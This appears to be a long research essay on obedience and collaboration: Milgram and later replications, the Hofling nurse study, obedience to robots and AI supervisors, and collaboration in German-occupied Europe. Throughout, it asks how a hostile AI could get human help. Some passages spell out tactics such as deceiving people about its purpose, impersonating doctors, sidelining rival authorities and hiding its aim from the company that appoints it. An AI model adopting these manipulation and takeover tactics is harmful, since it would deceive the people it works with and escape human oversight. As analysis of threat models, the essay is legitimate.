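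In the first version, the learner banged on the wall at 300 volts and again at 315, and then stopped answering. Milgram (1963) reported that 26 of the 40 men went on to 450 volts, and that nobody stopped before 300. Many of the men sweated, trembled or stammered as they gave the shocks. Psychiatrists who read a description of the experiment had expected about one person in a thousand to go to 450 volts.

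### What raised and lowered obedience

Milgram ran 23 versions of the experiment and changed something each time. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, checked the results against his handwritten data sheets. These are some of their counts:

| Version | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Learner bangs on the wall but says nothing | 26 of 40 |
| Learner cries out and protests | 25 of 40 |
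| Participant reads the questions and someone else presses the switches | 37 of 40 |
| Experimenter leaves and can be reached by phone | 9 of 40 |
| Experimenter leaves recorded instructions | 15 of 40 |
| Two experimenters disagree about going on | 4 of 20 |
| Two other "teachers" refuse to go on | 4 of 40 |
| Experimenter leaves an ordinary man in charge | 11 of 20 |
| An ordinary man suggests higher shocks but has no authority | 4 of 20 |
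| Participant chooses the voltage | 1 of 40 |
| Learner is the participant's friend or relative | 3 of 20 |

The figure for the disagreeing experimenters comes from the second part of the session, because the first part ended at 150 volts. Haslam and his co-authors also set aside two versions in which the experimenter wanted the shocks to stop. In one, the learner himself asked to go on, and in the other, the learner and the experimenter swapped places. All 40 people in these two versions stopped before the end.

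Over the remaining 21 versions, 323 of 740 people (43.6%) went to 450 volts. That average depends on which versions Milgram ran, so it doesn't estimate how often people obey in general. The range is more informative, from almost nobody giving the maximum shock when the choice was theirs to almost everybody going along when another person pressed the switch. Haslam and colleagues found in a statistical analysis that the strongest influence was whether somebody explicitly directed people to raise the voltage.

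Some of these findings are encouraging for an AI that wants to give orders, because many of the jobs it would need done are more like reading out the questions than pressing the switch. For example, a bookkeeper who pays the electricity bill for a warehouse full of computers is several steps away from anyone who gets hurt.

An AI that sends its orders by phone or text resembles the experimenter who left the room. Milgram noticed that some participants in that version assured the experimenter over the phone that they were raising the voltage while they kept pressing the lowest switch. An AI with a camera on the switches would have caught them, but it would still have had to make them obey. It would also need to keep rival authorities away, since most people stopped when a second experimenter objected.

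### Later replications

Ethics committees no longer allow Milgram's full procedure, so Jerry Burger, a psychologist at Santa Clara University, stopped his replication at 150 volts, when Milgram's learner first demanded to be let out. About four in five of the people who went past that point in Milgram's experiment continued to 450 volts. In *Replicating Milgram* (2009), Burger found that 70% of his participants were ready to go past 150 volts, compared with 82.5% in the comparable version of Milgram's experiment, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

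Burger also had some participants first watch another person refuse, which he says had "no apparent effect on obedience levels" (quoted in Econlib, 2017). Milgram's two rebels cut obedience to 4 in 40 participants, but they quit at 150 and 210 volts, so most of their influence came after the point where Burger's experiment ended. One refusal may also be easier to ignore than two.

*Would You Deliver an Electric Shock in 2015?* (Doliński, Grzyb and colleagues, 2017) reports that 90% of 80 people in Poland pressed the tenth switch, which was labelled 150 volts and was the highest allowed in the shortened procedure. Burger used a harder test, counting people who were ready to continue after the 150-volt shock rather than those who gave it. Neither study directly measured how many people today would go to 450 volts. A French television programme came closer by staging the full procedure as a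 game show, and 80% of the contestants gave the maximum shock, according to Scientific American's *Rethinking the Infamous Milgram Experiment in Authoritarian Times*.

So Milgram's finding extends beyond Yale in 1961, since people in other countries and decades have also done what an apparent authority told them, at least in a laboratory or in front of an audience.

### Whether they believed it

Somebody who presses a switch because he has realized the shocks are fake is not knowingly hurting anyone. In a questionnaire reported in Milgram's book *Obedience to Authority* (1974), 56% of 658 participants said they had fully believed that the learner was getting painful shocks, and another 24% said they had thought he probably was. The rest were unsure or thought he probably wasn't.

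Milgram's assistant Taketo Murata compared how far people went with how strongly they believed the shocks were real. Milgram never published this more detailed analysis, which the historian Gina Perry found in his archive. *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* (Perry, Brannigan and colleagues, 2020) reports that in 18 of the 23 versions of the experiment, people who fully believed in the shocks gave lower ones on average than people with doubts. Perry told Dolan that believers were two and a half times more likely to defy the experimenter (*Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram's experiments cast doubt on his claims*, 2019).

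In *True believers* (2024), the philosophers John Doris and Edouard Machery and the psychologist Laura Niemi argue that disbelief in the shocks can't explain most of the obedience in Milgram's experiments. In Scientific American's *Milgram's Infamous Shock Studies Still Hold Lessons for Confronting Authoritarianism*, they write that obedient and disobedient participants reported very similar levels of belief. They also ask why people would have been so upset by shocks they knew were fake.

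Milgram's published figures give some support to both sides. About 85% of those who defied him and 74% of those who obeyed had believed or probably believed that the shocks were real. It is fair to call these numbers similar. But of the 369 people who had no doubts, 139 (38%) went to 450 volts, compared with 52% of everyone else. On these figures, full believers were about 1.3 times as likely to defy him as the others, so Perry's figure of two and a half probably refers to odds or to a narrower comparison.

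People answered the questionnaire after Milgram had told them that the shocks were fake, and anyone who had gone to 450 volts had a good reason to remember having doubts. This would make obedient people look more sceptical than they were. Participants' distress is also weak evidence that they believed the shocks were real. In *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments* (Slater, Antley and colleagues, 2006), people gave shocks to a computer-generated woman. They all knew that she wasn't real, but those who could see and hear her still reacted in many ways as if she were.

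Believing that a shock hurts is also different from believing that it does lasting harm. In recordings of 91 conversations that Milgram's staff held with participants right after the sessions, most of the obedient participants explained that they hadn't thought the learner was really being harmed. In *New analysis suggests most Milgram participants realised the “obedience experiments” were not really dangerous*, Jarrett (2017) takes this as evidence that they had trusted the set-up. Their trust was reasonable, since a scientist had told them, correctly, that the shocks would cause no permanent damage.

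Emilie Caspar, a neuroscientist, uses real shocks to avoid the problem of whether participants believe the shocks are real. *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority* (Caspar, 2021) describes a design in which pairs of volunteers take turns giving and receiving mildly painful shocks. In a related experiment, reported in *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* (2022), Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues told each of 40 people to pass on 30 orders for a shock. On average they passed on 24.6, though 12 people said they had deliberately disobeyed at least once, in most cases to spare the victim.

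These results suggest that many people will knowingly cause a stranger pain when a scientist asks them to. More than a third of Milgram's participants who were convinced the shocks were real gave the maximum shock. But they thought they were helping to study how people learn, when the experiment was really testing their own obedience. Milgram needed an elaborate deception to get their help, including a false purpose that sounded worthwhile. He never tested whether they would give the same shocks for a purpose they knew to be bad.

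### The nurses and the unknown doctor

Two hospital experiments show how much a little more knowledge can affect obedience. In 1966 the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and his colleagues published *An Experimental Study in Nurse-Physician Relationships*. In their experiment, a man calling himself Dr Smith telephoned 22 nurses on duty, one at a time, and told each to give a patient 20 milligrams of a drug called Astroten. He promised to sign the paperwork when he arrived. The label gave a maximum daily dose of 10 milligrams, the drug was not on the approved list, and hospital rules barred nurses from taking such orders by phone from doctors they didn't know.

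Twenty-one of the 22 nurses set out to give the dose before an observer stopped them at the door. The drug was a sugar pill. When Hofling described the situation to 33 other nurses and nursing students, 31 said they would refuse.

Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson tried something similar in 1977 and got nearly the opposite result. Only 2 of their 18 nurses were prepared to give an overdose. This time the caller used the name of a real doctor at the hospital, which should have made the order more convincing. But the nurses knew the drug, and they could talk to each other before acting.

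The two experiments differed in several ways, so we can't tell how much each difference contributed. The drug's familiarity is a plausible cause, because a nurse who knows what an overdose does can't assume that the doctor has a good reason for ordering one. The chance to consult a colleague probably also made it easier to refuse, for the same reason that Milgram's participants found it easier to stop when somebody else had.

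Hofling's result is better evidence for the power of deception than for blind obedience, although it is often cited alongside Milgram's as evidence of the latter. The nurses knew they were breaking rules, but they didn't know that the drug was fictitious or that the caller wasn't a doctor, and they had no reason to think anybody wanted to hurt the patient. An AI that can imitate a doctor's voice could make the same call. If it said instead that it was an AI and wanted the patient dead, 21 nurses would be unlikely to comply.

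### Why people go along

Milgram's explanation was that people under an authority can enter an "agentic state," in which they see themselves as instruments for carrying out another person's wishes and no longer feel responsible for the result. They may hate what they are doing, as many of his participants seemed to, but they leave the decision to the person in charge.

The psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher disagree with this view of the participants. (Alexander Haslam is not the Nick Haslam who counted up Milgram's results.) In *Contesting the “Nature” Of Conformity* (2012), they argue that people commit vicious acts because they identify with an authority who presents those acts as virtuous. They call this engaged followership. On this theory, Milgram's participants went on because they believed in science and wanted to help it. *Shock Treatment* (2015), written with their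 colleague Kathryn Millard, argues similarly that Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps, knew what he was doing and showed initiative in doing it.

The most striking evidence for this theory is how people responded to the four prompts. Only "You have no other choice" is plainly an order, and it is the only one that never worked. Everyone who heard it in Burger's replication refused too. If people were obeying orders, the clearest order should have been the most effective.

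This evidence has a problem, though. The fourth prompt was given only to people who had already resisted three, and they were the hardest to persuade. In *Nothing by Mere Authority* (2014), Haslam, Reicher and Megan Birney avoided this by giving each participant only one of the prompts. The participants worked online, choosing insulting words to describe increasingly likeable groups of people. They persisted longer when the prompt appealed to science than when it sounded like an order.

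The Polish psychologists Tomasz Grzyb and Dariusz Doliński defend Milgram's explanation in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (2025). They point out that a polite request from a superior can work as a command. The fourth prompt also broke the experimenter's promise at the start that participants could leave at any time. Grzyb and Doliński give little weight to online studies in which nobody gets hurt or feels real pressure.

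They also found that some of the evidence for engaged followership fits it poorly. Its supporters had asked social psychologists to judge whether people in each version of Milgram's experiment would identify more with the experimenter or with the learner. For one of the versions with the most obedience, the psychologists thought people would identify more with the learner.

Experiments that vary the cause participants think they are serving have given mixed results. In *Engaged followership and toxic science* (2022), Birney, Reicher and colleagues told some people that they were helping neuroscience and others that they were helping social science, which seems less like real science to many people. The neuroscience group followed unpleasant instructions for longer in two studies, but not in a third. In *Doubting the power of prestige* (2025), Grzyb, Doliński and colleagues told some participants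 that the shock experiment was marketing research. Those participants obeyed about as much as the ones who thought it was science.

It is hard to believe that people felt deeply committed to marketing. A defender of the theory could reply that they identified with whatever project they had agreed to help, but then the theory would predict much less than it seemed to.

Recordings of Milgram's sessions are evidence against both accounts. David Kaposi, a psychologist at the Open University, listened to 140 of them. Medical Xpress (2021) reports that the experimenter rarely tried to inspire or bully people, and that they tended to leave when he argued with them. A polite "Please continue" kept most of them going.

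*Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments* (Petrova, 2026) describes an analysis of 136 recordings that Kaposi and David Sumeghy published in 2026. For every shock, the teacher had to complete five steps, such as announcing the voltage and reading out the correct answer. People who went to 450 volts got at least one step wrong in 48.4% of these sequences, compared with 30.6% for people who later quit. The obedient group's most common mistake was to read the next question while the learner was screaming and couldn't have heard it.

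Someone who cared about the science would presumably have waited for the screaming to stop, so the finding counts against engaged followership. Kaposi and Sumeghy see the sessions as a kind of coercion in which the rules had broken down and only the shocks continued. But mistakes became more common as the learner's protests grew, and people who quit early missed the worst of the protests, which may explain some of the gap between the groups. It is also impossible to tell from the recordings whether people rushed because they were frightened or because they had stopped believing in the experiment.

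People may also obey because they find it embarrassing to defy someone to his face. Grzyb and Dolinski report a comparison of the versions of Milgram's experiment. On average, about 11% of participants went to the end in versions where they could stop without directly clashing with the experimenter, and about 55% did in versions where they couldn't. Grzyb and Dolinski see the participant as torn between not wanting to hurt the learner and not wanting to let down the experimenter.

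They tried to shift that balance in their own experiment by having half of the 80 participants spend eight minutes teaching the learner before testing him. Of these, 77.5% went to 150 volts, compared with 90% of those who only did the testing. The difference could be due to chance, but those who had taught the learner needed more prompting.

### When the aim is openly hostile

In a hypothetical case, a technician at a power company takes instructions from an AI. He learns that the AI intends to use the power station against the public and that his next job is part of the plan. The AI tells him to carry on.

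If Milgram was right, people's obedience depends a lot on who backs the order. *Conflict experience and resolution underlying obedience to authority* explicitly defines this kind of obedience as requiring a legitimate authority. As long as the technician's managers tell him to do what the AI says, he may feel that the purpose is their responsibility, and he could continue for some time despite a bad conscience. But if the company disowns the AI, the AI's orders no longer carry the company's authority, and Milgram's participants stopped when the experimenter told them to. An AI that approaches a stranger and has no official role lacks this authority from the start.

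Engaged followership predicts that the technician will stop as soon as he understands the aim, whoever has signed the order, unless he shares that aim. Someone who did share it might help without an order and even show initiative, as Eichmann did. On this theory, an openly hostile AI could have followers, but only among people who already agreed with it or whom it could persuade.

If embarrassment explains most of the obedience, an AI's ability to get people to obey it depends on how awkward it is to refuse. A technician may find it hard to refuse a supervisor who is standing next to him, but he can ignore a message on a screen without feeling rude.

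All three explanations suggest that the AI would lose a lot of help if it were honest about a hostile aim, and that it could regain that help by lying. It could supply the missing authority by falsely claiming to hold an office, as Hofling's Dr Smith did, or the missing cause by giving a false purpose, as Milgram did. The classic experiments are therefore poor support for the view that authority makes deception unnecessary, because the authority in them relied on deception about the purpose.

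No experimenter has tested the prediction by telling participants that the person giving the orders wants to harm humanity. Officials who kept working under an occupying army were closer to that situation than any laboratory participant has been.

### Orders from a machine

*Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm* (Grzyb, Maj and Doliński, 2023) compared obedience to a humanoid robot with obedience to a man posing as a professor. Each told a group of 20 participants to give the shocks in a shortened Milgram procedure with ten switches.

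Science in Poland's *People will do harm when a robot tells them to* reports that participants obeyed a robot as often as they obeyed a professor, with 90% of each group pressing all ten switches. Two people refused the professor, at the seventh and ninth switches, and two refused the robot, both at the eighth.

With groups this small, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of 15 or 20 percentage points. The procedure also stopped at 150 volts, where nearly everyone obeys, so there was little room for the professor to get more obedience than the robot. The experiment does show that people will hurt someone a little when a robot tells them to, which was far from certain beforehand.

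The difference between obedience to humans and to machines has been bigger when the work was boring. At the University of Manitoba, Derek Cormier and colleagues asked people to rename computer files, in batches that grew from ten to thousands, and urged them on with prompts like Milgram's. In *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?* (2013), 86% kept going to the end of the 80-minute session for a human and 46% for a small humanoid robot. In a later study from the same laboratory, 38% kept going for a disc-shaped robot and 50% for a talking computer server, so looking human didn't seem to help much.

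The Polish team repeated the file-renaming task with a larger robot and found a smaller gap. SWPS University reports that in this study, published in 2025, 63% obeyed the robot and 75% obeyed the human. But people working for the robot averaged 82 seconds per file, against 23 seconds for those working for a human, and they finished 37% fewer files. A count of refusals alone would not show most of this difference.

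Haring, Satterfield and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming*, found the same reluctance when people searched radar images for targets. After people said they wanted to stop, a human coach kept civilians working for about 21 more minutes and a robot for less than 10. Military cadets, who are more used to following orders than most people, lasted about 28 minutes for a human and between 8 and 11 for a robot.

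On the other hand, people obeyed a machine as often as a human in a 2019 experiment by Tanja Schneeberger and colleagues. An animated character on a screen or a person on a video call asked them to do up to 18 embarrassing things, such as dancing like a chicken. About 45% did all 18 in either case. Perhaps people who have agreed to spend an hour on silly tasks don't much care who gives the instructions.

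None of these tasks involved doing something people would be ashamed of the next day. Lorenz Lanz, Roman Briker and Fabiola Gerpott came closer in *Employees Adhere More to Unethical Instructions from Human Than AI Supervisors* (2023), which reports four experiments with 1,701 people in all. In the two that compared an AI supervisor with a human one, people were less willing to follow unethical instructions from the AI, apparently partly because they saw less of a mind in it.

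But people sometimes follow a machine's advice as readily as a person's. In *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (2024), Margarita Leib, Nils Köbis and colleagues let people earn more by lying about the roll of a die. Advice that encouraged lying made them lie more, and advice from an AI had as much effect as advice from a person, even when they knew the source. Those people stood to gain by following the advice, though. An AI may be better at giving people permission to do what they already want to do than at making them act against their wishes.

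### Whose authority the machine has

The people who obeyed the Polish robot had answered an advertisement for a study. If they wondered whether the shocks were safe, they could reasonably assume that the people running it had checked, and that someone would step in if the robot went wrong. If so, they were trusting those people, and the robot was only passing on the instructions.

An institution's prestige seems to affect obedience less than one might expect. When Milgram moved his experiment from Yale to a shabby office in Bridgeport, an industrial town, 19 of 40 people still went to 450 volts, compared with 26 of 40 in the matching version at Yale. In 2025, Grzyb and colleagues found no significant difference between running the experiment inside and outside a university.

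But participants in the shabby office still had an organisation to trust, one that had hired the staff, bought the equipment and taken responsibility for what went on there. These experiments show that the organisation needn't be impressive, but they don't show that people will obey without one.

Milgram's two versions with an ordinary man are more useful here, because neither man had any authority of his own. When the experimenter left the man in charge, 11 of 20 participants continued to the highest voltage. When the man only suggested raising the voltage as his own idea, 4 of 20 did. The groups were small, and Haslam and colleagues think the difference came from how directly the man gave instructions. Still, the result is what we would expect if someone with authority can pass it to someone else, and a robot that a professor has put in charge is in much the same position as the man the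 experimenter left in charge.

Shane Saunderson and Goldie Nejat found something similar at the University of Toronto, where they had a humanoid robot called Pepper try to influence 32 people's answers in tests of attention and memory. The university's *If robots need to persuade humans, they shouldn't resemble authority figures* reports that Pepper was less persuasive when it played the boss than when it played a helpful equal. Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?* adds that people trusted the robot more when it was assisting a human in charge. The study tested persuasion rather than obedience, but it gives no sign that a robot gains much by claiming authority for itself.

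In a proper test, an AI with nobody behind it would contact strangers online, truthfully say that it was acting on its own, and instruct them to do something slightly harmful. A second group would get the same instructions in the name of a company. If the two groups obeyed equally, the authority would come from the AI itself. People who sign up on RentAHuman to run errands for AI agents can't substitute for this experiment, because they do it for money and can decline any task.

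An AI could hold a real position of authority, for example if a company made it a manager. Its staff would then have an ordinary reason to follow its orders, and it wouldn't have to lie about who was giving them. The AI would keep that authority only while the company supported it, so a hostile AI would have to hide its aim from the people who appointed it. As long as it deceived those few people, everyone below them might obey it without being lied to.

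## Collaboration with occupying powers

Between April and June 1940, Germany conquered Denmark, Norway, the Netherlands, Belgium and France, which together had about 65 million people. Under the occupation, it was mostly local officials who kept those people fed, policed and at work, and they knew they were working for the Germans. Historians call such help collaboration, though the word covers everything from running the waterworks to hunting down Jews.

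### How a small staff governed a country

Germany needed few administrators of its own in the countries it occupied. In *Postwar* (2005), the historian Tony Judt puts the number at 806 for Norway and 1,500 for France, where Germany also had about 6,000 police. Germany used roughly 1,600 civil officials in the Netherlands and fewer than a hundred in Denmark. Its military government in Belgium also left most administrative work to Belgians.

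These numbers don't include soldiers. By the end of the war, Germany had more than 350,000 troops in Norway, a country of three million. Most were there to fight off an Allied landing, but a Norwegian official who thought of refusing an order had to take them into account too.

The staff could be small because the existing administrations stayed in place. Denmark kept its king throughout the occupation and had its own working parliament and government until August 1943. In France, the armistice required officials in the occupied north to follow the German commanders' rules. Marshal Philippe Pétain's government, based in Vichy, ran the unoccupied south and much of the everyday business of the north. The Dutch and Belgian ministers fled to London and left their senior civil servants in charge.

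Those civil servants had respectable reasons to stay. In 1937 the Dutch government instructed officials to remain at their posts during an invasion as long as this helped the population more than the enemy. The Belgians spoke of a "policy of the lesser evil". If a decent mayor resigned, the Germans could replace him with a Nazi, and he would also lose his salary. This resembles the reasoning of people in groups who let a mouse die for €10 because somebody else would probably take the money anyway.

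The Germans asked for little at first. In October 1940 they told Dutch officials to fill in a form stating whether they had Jewish relatives, and nearly all did. In November the Germans suspended the officials whose forms showed they were Jewish. In January 1941 they ordered every Jew in the country to register, and Dutch municipalities did the paperwork. Deportations began in July 1942, and by the end of the war Germany had deported about 107,000 of the country's 140,000 Jews and murdered most of them. An official who filled in the form in 1940 hadn't agreed to what followed. But each new demand was only slightly worse than the one before, and someone who had already complied several times found it harder to explain why he was stopping.

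Some people tried to limit their cooperation in advance. Belgian bankers and industrialists, led by Alexandre Galopin, agreed to keep factories running so that Belgium could trade goods for food, but not to make weapons. This limit was hard to keep, because an army also needs steel, coal and cloth.

Germany paid for much of what it took, usually with its victims' money. France had to pay Germany 400 million francs a day for its own occupation, far more than the occupation cost. Germany used the surplus to buy goods from French firms, so a French manufacturer could earn an ordinary profit on a German army order funded by French taxpayers.

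### Four kinds of help

In *Collaborationism in France during World War II* (1968), the political scientist Stanley Hoffmann distinguished two of the reasons people served the occupiers. In state collaboration, a government deals with the occupier to serve what it sees as the national interest, either because it sees no choice or hopes to gain something. In collaborationism, people want the occupier to win because they share its ideas. René Bousquet, the head of the Vichy police, practised state collaboration when he bargained with the SS over how much control his force would keep. Jacques Doriot, who led a French fascist party, was a collaborationist and fought the Soviet Union in German uniform.

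Others collaborated for money. The most notorious Dutch example is Anton van der Waals, who infiltrated one resistance group after another and betrayed at least 83 people, half of whom died. *Truth and deception in the archives*, a 2026 article from NIOD, the Dutch institute for war documentation, describes his trial. His German handler testified that nobody had forced Van der Waals, and that he had received 1,100 guilders a month, bonuses of 5,000 and once 50,000.

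Van der Waals knew he was working for the Germans, so he is a good example of someone paid to help knowingly. But his job was to deceive others. He usually posed as an agent sent from London, and the resistance fighters who told him their secrets believed they were helping the Allies. Most of them would not have betrayed their groups for any salary. As in the Coinbase case, the scheme combined a paid, knowing helper with deception of people who were unlikely to help knowingly.

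By far the most common behaviour was accommodation, the historian Philippe Burrin's term in *La France à l'heure allemande* (1995) for adjusting to the occupier's presence without supporting it. Some of this was unavoidable, since a tram driver can't check his passengers' nationality, but people could also go further than they had to, for instance by learning German to get a better job.

A case in NIOD's article shows how dangerous accommodation could be for others. In 1944 a farmer near Enschede found Jews hiding in his father-in-law's henhouse and went to the village policeman, Hindrik Feikens. The farmer later said he had only wanted advice, while Feikens said the farmer had come to report them. Feikens wanted no part in persecuting Jews and told him to go to the police in town. But he then worried that the farmer would mention his refusal there, so that evening he went with him to the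 police station. The people in the henhouse had fled by the time the police arrived, but the police found them four months later in another hiding place, and only a child survived. Feikens had acted because he was afraid of getting into trouble. He had no sympathy for the Germans, and nobody had paid him extra.

### Counting collaborators

After the war, each country investigated people suspected of collaboration. The table gives rounded figures, with the share of the population in the last column.

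| Country | Cases or files opened | People convicted or punished | Share of population |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | over 300,000 | nearly 100,000 | about 1 in 400 |
| Netherlands | 425,000 | 55,000 to 85,000 | 1 in 165 to 1 in 105 |
| Belgium | 405,000 | 53,000 | about 1 in 155 |
| Norway | 93,000 | 46,000 | about 1 in 65 |
| Denmark | 40,000 (arrests) | 13,500 | about 1 in 290 |

Norway punished people simply for having belonged to Nasjonal Samling, the party of Vidkun Quisling, whom the Germans put in charge of a puppet government. Its higher punishment rate therefore doesn't show that Norwegians were six times as willing to collaborate as the French. Nasjonal Samling had about 43,000 members at its peak in 1943. The Dutch Nazi party had about 100,000 and the Danish one about 20,000, while the largest Flemish nationalist party in Belgium had tens of thousands. The Danish Nazis won about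 2% of the vote in an election held under occupation in March 1943.

France has a more detailed list, in a secret 2,106-page report that French military intelligence drew up in 1944 and 1945. Cagé, Dagorret and colleagues (2020) digitised it for *Heroes and Villains*. Its 95,314 entries include 17,968 members of the fascist party RNP, 9,403 of Doriot's party, and 15,404 of the Milice, a militia that hunted Jews and members of the Resistance. Another 5,274 people had worked for the Gestapo. Only 1,550 are listed as economic collaborators, though far more people must have done business with the Germans. The compilers wanted names of "suspect or doubtful" people to investigate, so some of those listed may not have collaborated.

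People listed as collaborators are a small share of the population, but an occupier needs only a few enthusiasts as long as most people carry on with their jobs. Very few of the people who did so were listed as collaborators.

### Why a file is not proof

The largest collection of evidence on individual collaborators is the CABR, a Dutch archive in The Hague with 30 million pages on about 425,000 people. In January 2025 the National Archives put the names of suspects online. It had planned to publish the files too, but the privacy regulator warned that this would break European law (ABC News, *Dutch delve into family pasts as the names of accused Nazi collaborators*). Since July 2025 visitors have been able to read the digitised part of the archive on five secure computers in the reading room (Huygens Institute, *Largest Dutch WWII archive digitally available from 1 July*, 2025).

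A relative's name in the index proves very little. The National Archives explained that the index also includes people who were in the card system although nobody had suspected or accused them, DutchNews.nl (2025) reported. Courts never decided whether most of the real suspects were guilty. NIOD's article says that courts and tribunals dealt with 13% of the cases. Prosecutors released 90,000 people on conditions in 1946 because the camps were full and any sentence would probably have been no longer than the time already served. They dropped more than 200,000 other cases, often before finishing the investigation.

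It is uncertain what share of suspected collaborators were tried or convicted. NIOD's *The War in Court Consortium* reports that 20% of the suspects were convicted, more than the 13% who supposedly had a hearing. A historian interviewed for the BBC's *Names of 425,000 suspected Nazi collaborators published* said about 15% of cases went to court. These figures may count different things, such as files and people.

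The statements in the files are also unreliable, because the people who made them wanted to clear themselves or see someone else punished. Van der Waals claimed for years that he had followed a British agent's orders, and admitted only on the morning of his execution that he had invented the man. Bernard Loohuis, a young man who had joined the SS, falsely confessed to killing about 10,000 prisoners at Buchenwald and Dachau. Detectives asked him to draw the two camps and showed the drawings to former inmates, who could tell that he had never been to either.

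A conviction often establishes only one narrow point. Prosecutors could convict a Dutch SS volunteer by proving that he had joined, so in many cases they never asked what he had done on the eastern front. And the lack of a file on someone doesn't show that they refused to help. A municipal clerk who copied out the register of Jews as part of his normal job may never have interested a prosecutor.

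### Where officials refused

The deportation of the Jews was the worst thing the occupiers asked officials to help with, and officials responded in very different ways. In July 1942 Bousquet agreed that French police would arrest foreign Jews. On 16 and 17 July, police in Paris used their own card index to arrest about 13,000 people, including more than 4,000 children. Their lists had contained about 27,000 names, but many people escaped because someone, in some cases a policeman, had warned them. Trains had taken about 42,000 Jews from France by the end of 1942, and about 76,000 by the end of the war, nearly a quarter of the Jews in the country.

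German police began rounding up Denmark's Jews on the night of 1 October 1943, but Danish police refused to take part. A German diplomat, Georg Duckwitz, had leaked the date, and over the following weeks Danes hid their Jewish neighbours and helped them cross to Sweden. About 7,200 of Denmark's roughly 7,800 Jews escaped, and the Germans deported about 470. Danish coastguards mostly ignored the crossings. The fishermen who carried the refugees often charged for the risk, on average about 1,000 kroner a person.

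National character is a poor explanation for the contrast, because the same Danish police had arrested hundreds of communists in June 1941, going beyond what the Germans had asked for. By October 1943, Germany was losing the war. The Danish government had resigned five weeks earlier rather than accept martial law, so no Danish minister was telling the police to cooperate. Sweden was close and had publicly offered to take the refugees in. The Germans also made less effort than elsewhere and told their men not to break down doors. French police had received their orders fifteen months earlier from their own government, and the first people they had to arrest were foreigners.

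Comparing Brussels and Antwerp avoids some of these problems, because the two Belgian cities had the same occupier at the same time. In June 1942 the mayors of Brussels refused to hand out the yellow stars that Jews had to wear, while Antwerp's administration handed them out. In August, Antwerp's police helped round up Jews. The Germans deported about two-thirds of Antwerp's Jews and a little over a third of those in Brussels. The cities differed in other ways, including a stronger antisemitic movement in Antwerp.

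The clearest refusal came from Norwegian teachers. In February 1942 Quisling ordered them to join a union that would teach his party's ideas, and at least 8,000 of about 12,000 wrote letters refusing. The police arrested some 1,100 and shipped about 500 of them to the Arctic port of Kirkenes for forced labour. The rest still didn't join, and Quisling gave up. The teachers were key position-holders only as a group, because Quisling had no other teachers. They also had their own organisation, which Gene Sharp thought successful noncooperation required. In November 1942, however, Norwegian policemen rounded up Jews in Oslo for deportation to Auschwitz.

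These officials knew only part of what they were helping to do. French policemen knew that the Germans had asked for the deportations, and they could see much of the harm as they separated families and put them on trains. But the Germans lied to them about the final aim, saying that the deportees were going to work in the east. In September 1942 Pierre Laval, Vichy's prime minister, asked the SS what he should tell foreign diplomats, and they agreed he would say that the deportees were being sent to work in Poland. Some officials surely guessed that this was false, since the deportees included toddlers and invalids who could not work, and Laval's question suggests that he would rather have a story to tell than investigate.

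The deportation of Jews from Paris bears on the thesis that an AI would not need to deceive people. The Germans had total military control of the city and an obedient police force, yet they still thought it worthwhile to lie to the police about where the trains were going. They also lied to the victims, more of whom might have resisted or hidden had they known. We can't tell how many policemen would have refused to take part if they had known about the gas chambers.

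### How help fell as Germany began to lose

In 1940 most people in western Europe thought Germany had won. An official who refused to cooperate would give up his career, and perhaps his freedom, for a cause that looked lost. By 1943 he had to think about what would happen to him if Germany lost the war.

The sum from the section on money can be adapted to his position. Pay, *w*, and moral cost, *m*, stay as they were. Let *r* be the value of what the occupier will take from him if he refuses, such as his ration card or his liberty, *q* his estimate of the chance that the occupier will lose, and *L* what his countrymen will do to him in that case. He helps when

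*w* + *r* > *m* + *qL*

Suppose *w* is 10, *r* is 30, *m* is 15 and *L* is 100, in arbitrary units. If he thinks Germany has a 10% chance of losing, helping has a downside of 25 and an upside of 40, so he helps. Once he puts the chance at 30%, the downside is 45 and he stops, although his work and his conscience haven't changed. The pay of 10 would never have been enough without the threat.

Cooperation with Germany weakened in France and Denmark from 1943. In the first three months of that year, Vichy met a German demand for 250,000 workers by conscripting young men. That summer many of those called up went into hiding, and some joined armed bands in the hills. When Germany demanded hundreds of thousands more workers in 1944, it got a few tens of thousands. In August 1943, a month after Mussolini fell from power, Vichy's head of government, Pierre Laval, refused to strip recently naturalised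 Jews of their French citizenship, a step that would have made them easier to deport. In Denmark, acts of sabotage rose from about 120 in 1942 to almost 1,000 in 1943. Strikes spread through Danish towns in August 1943, and the government resigned.

As people in occupied countries became less willing to cooperate, Germany had to use more of its own people. Chevandier writes in *Feinde oder Kollegen?*, a German-language study of the French railways, that 34,000 German railway workers were in western France in the weeks before the Normandy landings, partly to make up for their French colleagues' reluctance to work and partly to prevent sabotage. The French railway company employed about 400,000 people nationwide. In September 1944 the Germans stopped trusting the Danish police altogether, arrested them, and sent about 2,000 to concentration camps. Denmark had no regular police force for the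 rest of the war.

But other things changed in 1943 besides the expectation that Germany would lose. Germany was asking for much more, and a man who would stamp forms for the Germans in 1941 might object to his own son's deportation to a factory in the Ruhr, whoever was winning. The Allies were also dropping weapons to the Resistance, which made resisting more practical. I don't know of any study that separates these causes convincingly.

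The most committed collaborators, by contrast, often tied themselves more closely to the losing side as defeat approached. Vichy created the Milice in January 1943, when the German army at Stalingrad was about to surrender. Its leader, Joseph Darnand, was a decorated hero of the First World War who hated the Germans and considered joining the Resistance as late as 1943. He ended the war in an SS uniform, and the French shot him. Because he had hunted the Resistance, he could expect little mercy from it, which gave him more reason to keep fighting as Germany's defeat drew near.

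### Pétain's old soldiers

Cagé and colleagues used the battle of Verdun in 1916 as a natural experiment to study why some places produced more collaborators than others. The French army rotated its regiments through the battle as needed, and Pétain commanded there only from 26 February to 1 May, so whether a regiment served under him was more or less a matter of chance. Because most regiments recruited from a particular area, the researchers could compare the home towns and villages of soldiers who had fought under Pétain with those of soldiers who had fought at Verdun later or not at all.

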